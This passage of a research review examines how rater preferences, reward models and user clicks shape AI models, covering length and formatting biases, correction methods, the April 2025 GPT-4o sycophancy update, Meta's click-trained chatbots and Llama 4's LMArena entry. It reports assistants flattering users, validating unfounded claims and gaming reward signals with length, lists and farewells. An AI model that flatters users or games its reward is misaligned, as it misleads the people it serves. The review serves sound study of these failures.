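Quality control can remove the minority altogether. Any five votes between two options include at least three identical ones, so a developer who keeps the three most similar votes will record perfect agreement on every pair. Nvidia keeps the three closest votes, but they may not match because its scale is graded. For HelpSteer2, Nvidia's supplier also removed annotations from people who consistently disagreed with others. In the fasting example, raters who fast agree with a random colleague 20% of the time, while the other raters do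 so 80% of the time, so such a rule would exclude exactly the raters who fast.

Wang and colleagues report that agreement on helpfulness in HelpSteer2 rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines and applied these checks, and to 0.791 after they also dropped the samples on which annotators disagreed most. In all, Nvidia and its supplier discarded about half of the annotations. Clearer guidelines probably resolved some misunderstandings, but the scores do not separate that improvement from the effect of removing dissent. The team notes that annotators can differ because of individual preferences.

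OpenAssistant merged rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. The method compares replies two at a time and counts how many people prefer each one. It then accepts these results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would create a cycle. If two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the merged ranking is A, B, C. It omits the third volunteer's preference for B over A, whether that preference was a mistake or a real disagreement.

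Developers could tell these cases apart if they kept each rater's labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Davani and colleagues in which models that kept individual annotators' perspectives could outperform majority voting on subjective tasks. Telling the cases apart requires several labels from the same rater. If everyone in the fasting example had a 20% chance of preferring the plain reply, a given rater would choose it ten times in a row about once in ten million attempts. If a fifth of raters did so, that would be clear evidence of a real group, which anonymous votes could not provide. The developer could then train the assistant to leave out the joke when a user is fasting.

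Separate labels help much less when people disagree at random, or when each person rates only one or two pairs. They also don't justify giving weight to a mistake that some raters make consistently. If a fifth of raters always get the same sum wrong, the developer should follow the correct answer.

### Instructions may matter more

A developer can change its instructions more easily than its workforce, and Nvidia's data suggest that guidance can reduce raters' attention to style. The correlation between an answer's wordiness and its perceived helpfulness was 0.26 in the original HelpSteer and 0.06 in HelpSteer2. The correlation between perceived helpfulness and character count fell from 0.20 to 0.08. Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced the HelpSteer2 annotators less. However, the HelpSteer2 answers were also about three times as long on average and came from stronger models,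 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the guidelines.

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons annotators wrote for their choices. It found criteria close to the official ones in 90.1% of the explanations, style in 5.9% and agreement with the user in 1.4%. The team attributes this to its instruction to focus on substance. But annotators told to judge substance will tend to give substantive reasons, and they may not notice when length or flattery has swayed them.

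Instructions can also create a preference directly. Nvidia told its HelpSteer3 coding annotators to check whether code had enough comments to be readable. A model trained on their choices might learn to add comments because of that instruction, rather than because of the annotators' nationalities. OpenAssistant asked contributors for concise replies in its guidelines, but a progress bar under the text box encouraged them to write longer ones.

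Raters do not always follow guidance that takes effort. Anthropic mostly let its workers decide what counted as helpful, but it told them that lying is not helpful. It did not expect them to check many facts, but its detailed instructions warned them to be very suspicious of web links because the model often invented them. Bai and colleagues found that workers still often preferred answers containing links that did not work.

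None of these projects showed two groups of people the same answers under two sets of instructions, as a developer would have to do to compare the effects of instructions and demographics.

### Whose opinions the models expressed

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) surveyed language models rather than raters, comparing their answers to US opinion poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. The gap between the models and these groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback were closest to liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans. Groups whose views the models reflected poorly included people over 65 and widowed people. One tuned model expressed approval of President Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, although the public was divided.

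The researchers noted that these leanings partly matched the profile of InstructGPT's contractors, who were young and highly educated. This is weak evidence that the contractors caused the leanings, because most of those who answered the survey were not American, and the models were also shaped by the text used in earlier training and the company's own instructions. Kilcher and colleagues ran a small political test of a model trained on OpenAssistant's data, which came mostly from young men. They found its answers more balanced and varied than ChatGPT's, but they call that result very preliminary.

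Newer models do not share one political lean. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six models on 220 contested questions. On public policy, three models adopted and amplified the user's position, one overrode it, and two declined to reach a verdict. All six could argue either side at full strength when asked. The researchers attribute these differences to training, which includes much more than raters' choices.

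A model that agrees with everyone may still have a position of its own. In the most compliant case, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity identified the model's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. Pushing that activity in the opposite direction reversed the advice in two of the three open-weight models, whose internal workings outsiders can examine. Polling a model for its opinions could therefore miss a position that still influences its advice.

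The way researchers ask questions also affects the results. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) has models answer survey questions in their own words rather than choose from a fixed list, and a second model assigns each answer to an option. It compares how well base models and their tuned versions can imitate a given population. A model can be good at imitating retired people, for instance, without expressing their views by default.

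### Reading a list of demographics

Rater demographics are most useful for identifying underrepresented groups. OpenAssistant's survey, for example, had few women or older respondents, so a developer has good reason to check how these groups judge the finished model. Developers can then test reward models directly for bias using dialect and political statements.

The choice of traits limits what a list of annotators' characteristics can reveal. All the datasets compared in *Who and What?* (2026) record annotators' age and gender, but only one, D3CODE, includes a measure of their moral values. If annotators disagree about an answer because of their values, a table of ages and genders may show no pattern. The list would also be more informative if it gave each group's share of the ratings as well as its share of the annotators.

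A perfectly balanced pool can still be biased, because a preference for longer answers may be equally strong in every group.

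## What experiments on reward models and tuned assistants find

Rater bias affects users only if it carries over into the reward model and then into the tuned assistant. Researchers can test both steps by altering the data, retraining the models and comparing the results. Most of these experiments use small open models, so the effects may differ in size in the largest commercial assistants.

### Length in the early experiments

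In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on three preference datasets. Human annotators made the choices in WebGPT, a question-answering dataset. In the Stack Exchange data, upvotes on a technical forum decided which answer counted as better. RLCD used no raters. Its creators prompted a model for good answers and for deliberately unhelpful ones, and recorded the good ones as preferred.

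| | WebGPT: human raters | Stack Exchange: upvotes | RLCD: no raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average answer length in tokens (words or parts of words), before and after tuning | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain due to longer answers | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate against the untuned model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
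| Win rate after tuning for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To estimate how much of the gain came from length, the team grouped answers of similar length and compared tuned with untuned answers within each group. On WebGPT, the estimate was 98%, but it rests on few comparable answers because tuned and untuned answers hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer, the estimate was 85%.

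The last row comes from a run without any reward model. The score was simply

1 − |length / target − 1|

which is highest when an answer reaches a target length. This did about as well as the real reward model. AI judges decided the contests, and they may favour long answers themselves, but length alone can't explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight untuned answers produced longer text than length-only tuning and won only 48% and 52% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the assistant has to become more descriptive to reach the target. If so, some of the extra length was useful.

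WebGPT's raters only mildly preferred longer answers, with a preference equivalent to a reward gap of 0.23. Yet among answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. During training, its predictions for most pairs remained low in confidence. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. The reward model may have learned mostly from a small set of easy pairs in which length predicted the winner.

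*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar jump in experiments at Google. In the summarisation data, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones. After tuning, summaries were twice as long and copied twice as much text from the source, although raters had favoured copying only slightly.

The team had combined five reward models, hoping their errors would cancel. When the researchers drew many candidate summaries and kept the one the ensemble scored highest, a larger reward model rated it above the untuned model's summary 90% of the time, against 85% when a single reward model did the scoring. But all five models favoured longer summaries, so combining them left that bias in place. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that a growing ensemble converges on its members' average judgement, which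 removes independent errors and keeps shared ones.

### How little biased data is enough

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) deliberately added a formatting bias to preference data. From UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, they deleted every pair that contained the format under study. They then added a few pairs in which the answers differed only in that format, always marking the formatted one as preferred. They trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs for each format. An unbiased model would score the formatted answer higher about half the time.

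| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Chooses the answer with bold text | Chooses the answer with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The bottom row corresponds to at most about 500 pairs, but the conditions were ideal for planting a bias. The planted pairs were the only ones with bold text or lists, and all of them reflected the same preference. In a real dataset, raters disagree, and other pairs would partly contradict the biased ones. The experiment is most relevant to rare features. If only a few hundred pairs in a dataset contain emojis, a few raters with a consistent taste could determine how the reward model scores emojis.

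Zhang, Xiong and colleagues then tuned assistants with these reward models. They first tuned the chat version of Llama 3, which already used a lot of bold text and lists. DPO increased both, even with the reward model trained without planted pairs.

Training methods that keep scoring the assistant's newest answers amplified the bias further. In an experiment with a model that used less formatting, one round of DPO on 20,000 prompts had about the same effect as ordinary DPO on 60,000. Later rounds, in which the assistant wrote new answers for the reward model to compare, increased the bias, as did PPO. Adding bold text is an easier way to raise the reward than improving an argument, and each round gives training another chance to reinforce it.

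### Five features compared with human judgement

A reward model that scores lists highly is a problem only if people value them less. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore collected human judgements on the same counterfactual pairs that they gave to models. They studied padding, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 prompts for each. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two versions, rather than using the original answer, because rewriting can change other things by accident. Three people judged each pair.

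The models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the padded version in 60.1%. Overall, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, four reward models disagreed with it more than half the time. The models' choices were closest to people's on lists, which people also liked, and they chose flattering answers about as often as people did. Three commercial models acting as judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

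The 39.4% figure probably overstates the models' errors. If people preferred the padded version 55% of the time in every pair, a reward model that learned this perfectly would score the padded version slightly higher every time. But a majority of three people would choose it in only about 57% of pairs, so the model would disagree with the majority in the other 43% without having made a mistake.

The direction of the preferences is better evidence. Averaged over the five features, people's choices correlated slightly negatively with the feature (−0.12), while a reward model's choices correlated positively (+0.36). A reward model that faithfully copied people's mild dislike would also have shown a negative correlation.

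Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the reward models' biases in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, on which all four models had trained. When only one answer was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time, even though people disliked jargon in the counterfactual pairs. One possible explanation is that technical terms often appear in expert answers, so the models learned to reward the terms instead of the expertise. Another is that the two groups of raters had different tastes. Skywork also pools many datasets, and people may not have made all the choices in it.

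### Dialects and names

Some biases affect groups of people more than styles of writing. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' scores for texts in African American Language and matching texts in White Mainstream English. The models' accuracy in matching human preferences was 4% lower on average for the African American Language texts, and they often gave those texts lower scores. The researchers used both human-written texts and machine translations, which matters because a clumsy translation could deserve a lower score.

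Mire and colleagues note that unrepresentative groups of raters may be one reason reward models judge African American Language less accurately. A base model that was trained on little African American Language could also lower accuracy, whoever the raters were.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, simulated raters so that their biases were known. They ended each answer in UltraFeedback with a first name that signalled a gender and a race, and generated votes from 60 artificial raters. Two thirds of these raters favoured Black-coded names and the rest leaned the other way. In pairs that differed only in the name, the answer with the Black-coded name won about 67% of the time. The starting model signed with Black-coded names 52% of the time, and after DPO a small model did so 99% of the time. The experiment shows how a two-to-one preference can become nearly universal behaviour,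 but it provides no evidence about real raters' prejudices.

### Are raters the cause?

These experiments with planted biases show that skewed choices are enough to bias an assistant, but not that raters caused the biases in any particular assistant, since those can also arise in other ways.

In the table from Singhal and colleagues, the preference for length is strongest in the dataset with no raters. AI judges can also prefer longer answers more strongly than people do. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that the answers GPT-4 preferred in one large collection averaged 325 words, against 239 for the ones it rejected. In a sample of votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, the averages were 192 and 160. This comparison is rough because the two collections contain different answers.

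Tuning can also produce a habit that the recorded choices did not favour. In a dialogue dataset, Eisenstein and colleagues found lists in roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. After tuning, about half of the assistant's answers contained a list. The researchers suggest that reward models can make the same mistake when they score answers unlike any in their training data. Raters could still have favoured something related to lists, such as a clear sequence of steps, but the researchers did not measure this.

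In another of their experiments, the reward came from a model trained to recognise whether one text supports another, with no comparisons between summaries. The assistant learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which make fewer specific claims that could be wrong.

A reward model usually starts as a language model, called the base model, and keeps some of what it has already learned. Eisenstein and colleagues trained five base models that differed only in their random seed, which set their starting values and the sample of text they were trained on. Reward models built on these bases and trained on the same preferences were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two reward models with different bases chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson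 and colleagues (2026) trained reward models under controlled conditions and attribute some of the models' value biases to the base model.

Imitating warm sample conversations before the preference stage could make a model sycophantic, even if no rater chooses a flattering answer. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* article by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher. According to its title, training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues also found some sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began.

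**AI-written answers.** Raters mostly compare text written by language models, so their choices can link a model's style to quality. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models respond to such styles. They measured how probable each answer was under one language model, relative to its probability under nine others, and compared this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1, but for some language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4–16% of the variation in how the rewards rank answers. The measurements do not show where the reward models' preferences came from.

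A strong rater bias may also have no clear effect on the assistant, so the strength of a bias among raters is a poor guide to its effect. In MultiPref, human raters favoured answers at least one and a half times as long as the alternative in about 73% of the relevant comparisons, and they favoured Markdown formatting at about the same rate. Ferrara and colleagues found that DPO made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer, a clear increase from 289. The share of answers with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, which was within the margin of error.

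To isolate the raters' contribution, an experiment would have to train the same base model on the same answers twice, using ratings from a different group of people each time. None of these experiments did that. The claim that a particular assistant writes long answers because raters prefer them is usually plausible but untested against other explanations.

### What corrections gain and cost

The simplest correction is to balance the data. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. The results varied widely:

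- On Stack Exchange, the correlation between length and reward disappeared. The reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, but the assistant trained on it wrote much shorter answers and beat the ordinary tuned assistant 57% of the time.
- On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing.
- On RLCD, the correlation barely changed (from 0.67 to 0.62), and the resulting assistant was worse.

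Bharadwaj and colleagues added data instead of removing it. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and kept the original verdict. Further training on these pairs cut the model's average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in general accuracy. Disagreement fell most for vagueness and jargon, by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points, and by only 3.4 points for length.

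Disagreement between the reward models and people rose for lists (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and for flattery (from 40.6% to 44.4%). The models had favored these features no more than people did, and training on the new pairs made them favor the features less. Developers should therefore measure human preferences before deciding to correct for a feature.

**Separate scores for quality and format.** Zhang, Xiong and colleagues adapted an earlier method for length, called ODIN, in which the reward model gives each answer two scores. Training fits their sum to the choices:

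P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid([q(A) + f(A)] − [q(B) + f(B)])

An extra term in the training objective pushes the quality score q to be uncorrelated with the amount of formatting and the format score f to be highly correlated with it. The developer can then discard f and tune the assistant on q. The table compares this method with deleting all pairs that contain bold text or lists. The last four columns give accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better answer.

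| Training method | Chooses bold | Chooses lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Deletion | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deletion reduced the bias but removed 57% of the data. Using two scores reduced it nearly as much, with little loss of accuracy. This method needed an adjustment for bold text, which is so rare that many training batches contained none. Without the adjustment, correcting for bold cut accuracy on chat to 84.2% or lower. The researchers used the corrected model to rerank existing assistants but did not tune a new one.

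**Editing the reward model's internal activity.** Fein and colleagues corrected finished reward models without retraining them. For length, they recorded a model's internal activity on long and short versions of correct answers and took the difference between the two averages. This difference gives a direction p, scaled to length 1, that represents wordiness. They then replaced the activity h behind each score with

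h − (p · h) p

which removes whatever part of h points in that direction.

The method also reduced a bias against hedging. Before the correction, opening the right answer with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" cut the five reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Afterwards, when two answers differed only in hedging, the models preferred the hedged one on questions they had misjudged and the direct one on questions they had judged correctly. On a general test, average accuracy fell by less than a point with the length correction and did not change with the hedging correction. When the length-corrected models chose the best of 64 answers to maths problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

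In a related test, however, the correction's effect depended on its strength. The team measured the correlation between each reward model's preferred level of stated confidence and its accuracy. The full correction raised it from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. At half strength, the second model's correlation did not fall.

This approach did not work well for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's wrong suggestion. With the suggestion added, the models favored agreeing with the user on 24% to 63% of questions. The correction could not reduce this without also weakening justified agreement or causing other problems. Inside these models, the signal for agreeing with a user seems to overlap with signals useful for judging answers.

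**Estimating the raters' bias during training.** Ferrara and colleagues add a bias term to DPO for a feature that the developer names in advance. If m is the difference that appears inside the sigmoid in ordinary DPO, the new loss is

−log sigmoid(m + θ_k × d)

where θ_k is rater k's bias towards the feature. The number d is 1 if only the chosen answer has the feature, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. Suppose θ_k is 1 and the assistant does not yet favour either answer. A choice that follows the rater's bias then has a weight of 0.27 in training, while a choice against it has a weight of 0.73. Ordinary DPO gives both 0.5.

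In the experiment with names, the method removed 81–95% of the shift that DPO had caused. That was a favourable test, because the simulated raters behaved exactly as the method assumes. With MultiPref's real raters, it removed about half of the added length. For the finished assistant, one shared term worked about as well as a separate term for each rater, so developers can use the method on anonymous votes. The separate terms did recover the simulated raters' biases accurately, which could help developers give raters feedback.

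The votes show how much more biased one rater is than another, but not how biased the raters are overall, because a bias they all share cannot be distinguished from quality by looking at choices alone. The method therefore keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting model, unless the developer sets another target. If longer answers really are better, the correction may also remove some of that improvement.

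### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

Suppressing one bias can strengthen another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. A simple invented case shows how this works. Suppose a reward model adds 0.20 points for each standard deviation of extra length and another 0.20 for each standard deviation of extra confidence. A developer removes the length bonus and leaves the confidence bonus alone. If both features follow bell curves in the starting model's answers, the exponential formula with β = 0.1 gives these results:

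| Length and confidence in the starting model's answers | Rise in confidence with the length bonus | Rise in confidence without it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers are less confident (correlation −0.5) | 1 standard deviation | 2 standard deviations |
| No relationship | 2 | 2 |
| Longer answers are more confident (correlation 0.5) | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, hedging adds length, so the reward for length had been limiting the rise in confidence. Removing that reward doubles the rise. The reward model is identical in all three rows, so testing it alone would show the same successful correction each time.

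Lamparth and colleagues observed this kind of shift in a real training run. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and subtracted a penalty for each token from its reward. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Tuning without the penalty caused none of these changes. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Brevity itself may have caused some of the lost accuracy, since shorter answers leave less room for reasoning.

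Ferrara and colleagues found a similar problem with R-DPO, an existing method that penalises length. With the penalty at its published strength, a small model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, and the share containing Markdown rose to 70%, higher than under ordinary DPO.

A fixed test set cannot rule this out. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same corrected reward model, with the same score on every such test, can produce four different outcomes depending on the assistant that the developer tunes:

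- the assistant improves and no other unwanted feature changes
- the assistant improves, but another unwanted feature changes too
- the assistant fails to improve, and another unwanted feature changes
- the assistant gets worse because the correction went too far

This holds even if the test always identifies the better answer correctly, because it doesn't show how the tuned assistant's answers will differ from the ones in the test.

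One published correction for length bias estimates how reward rises with length across many prompts and subtracts the trend. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models and found that the overall correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04 on average. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favoured the shorter ones after the correction, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original link with length. Tuning depends on comparisons within a prompt, so the overall figure made the correction look much better than it was.

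A review of 30 published works on correcting preference learning found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias was gone. In five, the quality of the selected or tuned answers fell in at least one setting. Another twelve found that the quality of such answers improved, but did not check a full set of other features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in quality.

A developer who reports correcting a length bias should publish results from an assistant tuned with the corrected reward, or at least from answers selected with it. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy. They also advise reporting whether the correction changed the overall scale of the scores, since a change in scale alters how strongly tuning acts on them.

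Sycophancy is on that list partly because it varies with length. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom forum users had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A penalty on length could therefore favour sycophantic answers, although sycophancy did not rise in the training experiment. A developer who checks all three features could still miss a shift to a fourth.

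## What incidents in released assistants show

When a commercial assistant misbehaves, outsiders depend largely on the developer for an explanation, whereas researchers running an experiment know what they changed. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two such cases, and Meta has described what happened when it trained chatbots on users' clicks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week. The rollout finished the next day. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI, it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous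 version, which took about a day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave what it called an early assessment in a longer post on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

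Changes that look harmless separately can together lead an assistant to favor flattery over honesty. Suppose, as an invented example, an honest answer leads a flattering one by 0.40 points, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.15 points. With β = 0.1, an assistant that initially gave the two answers equally often would learn to give the honest one 98% of the time without the changes, 92% with any one of them, and only 38% with all three.

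OpenAI's tests before the launch did not catch the problem. Its fixed test sets generally gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the users' approval and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

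The A/B test was a poor check on this update. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. A model trained partly to get thumbs-up clicks should do well on such a test whether or not its advice is good.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B test results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and explain even small updates, including their known limitations.

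The episode is strong evidence that a training change can make a widely used assistant more sycophantic within a single update, and that users' approval can help the update pass testing, but it is much weaker evidence about which change was responsible. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so the recovery is consistent with any of the explanations. To isolate the effect of the click signal, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without it and keep everything else the same, and it reported no such test in its posts. Outsiders cannot run the test because they don't have the click data or know how OpenAI weighted its reward signals. OpenAI also did not say what its primary signal consisted of. If it included paid raters' choices, human ratings may have helped both to restrain the flattery and to cause it.

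### How users who click differ from paid raters

Unlike contractors, who rate whatever they are assigned, users choose whether to rate, and few do. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined a chat tool for programmers in which users rated only about 0.6% of turns. Rating habits also vary widely. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a survey of 526 people about ChatGPT's feedback buttons, in which 139 said they sometimes clicked a thumb when they used ChatGPT and 23 said they did so every time. Those 23 will supply far more than their share of the ratings.

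Users don't have a contractor's guidelines or a second answer for comparison, so they may click in reaction to the whole conversation. But they know what they wanted, while a contractor has to guess. OpenAI found clicks useful partly because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. Someone who asks for medical or legal advice often can't check it, and someone who asks whether to confront a colleague will click before finding out how the confrontation went.

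Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied this problem in feedback on Anthropic's Claude. They searched for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or scripting messages to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The comparison covers only users who chose to give feedback, and most of the harm is potential, since the researchers could rarely see what users did next. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, even the most common severe type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand.

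People judging replies to their own questions may be especially inclined to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far answers in three preference datasets validated the user. The preferred answer was more often the more validating of the pair than the less validating, but the overall gaps were small: 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right.

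When users made unfounded moral claims, the results varied by dataset. The difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask their own questions, 3.4 in HH-RLHF, where crowd workers played the part of a user, and −2.3 in Community Alignment. In the Arena data, the difference rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. These results fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that raters favour a misconception because they share it. But the three datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging a reply to oneself.

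### What happened when Meta trained on clicks

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that isolates the effect of clicks much better than OpenAI's episode does. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. The team trained a model to predict these hearts, counting every reply without one as a negative example, although most readers of a good reply don't leave a heart. The team then tuned three otherwise identical assistants, giving the heart predictor a different weight in each, and ran each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

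| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices, so the same training increased hearts from users while lowering a score meant to reflect annotators' preferences. The 28% gain amounts to roughly 280 extra hearts per million replies. It is weak evidence about the other 99.9% of replies, which got no heart under any version.

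Farewells increased because users tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have a heart, so the predictor scored the word highly even though the hearts were due to its position in the conversation. The most strongly tuned assistant sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish, and both tuned versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Answer length hardly changed, because the team had checked that the predictor did not reward it, but the tone became more cheerful. Han and colleagues also found that the predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals.

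A second Meta team found similar problems in chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models of user clicks are unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model trained on their clicks favours long answers over questions. They also click at the end of a chat, amid thanks and good wishes, which teaches the model to reward flattery. The team now uses predicted clicks only to help choose sample answers for the chatbot to imitate, and bases the main reward on rankings by trained annotators.

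Those rankings did not prevent every failure. The twelfth version of the chatbot won 70.7% of comparisons judged by a reward model, yet people used it less than its predecessor in a seven-day test. It also produced far more emojis. The team changed its annotation guidelines and data, and emoji use fell over the next three versions. This live test revealed a problem that the reward model had missed, whereas OpenAI's live test had given favorable results. One possible reason is that people tire of excessive emojis sooner than they tire of flattery.

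Nie and colleagues also found that a habit can grow during training even when it is hidden from the reward model. They removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot imitating earlier turns of the conversation. The reward model may also have favoured a cheerful tone that tends to come with emojis.

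### Llama 4 and the voters of LMArena

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental took second place on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed that the Maverick model they could download lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. The answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

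LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta described the entry as optimised for conversation. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and Meta had labelled the model experimental, but readers had no indication that the score belonged to a different model from the public one. AiNews reported that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it.

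The drop suggests that a developer can gain many places by tuning a model to voters' taste. Meta did not publish what else differed between the two versions, so it is uncertain how much of the gain came from style. The episode also shows that a developer can know voters' taste well enough to tune one product to it but not another.

Developers can exploit that taste by choosing among finished models as well as by tuning them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 anonymous Meta models on the site shortly before the Llama 4 release. Developers could test such variants privately and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for the competing developer Cohere, entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. With margins that size, the best of 27 identical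 models would on average score about 20 points above its true strength. If the variants differ in style, picking the winner also selects for whatever style voters like, even if the developer never trained on votes. The researchers did not have Meta's private scores and could not tell how Meta chose its entry.

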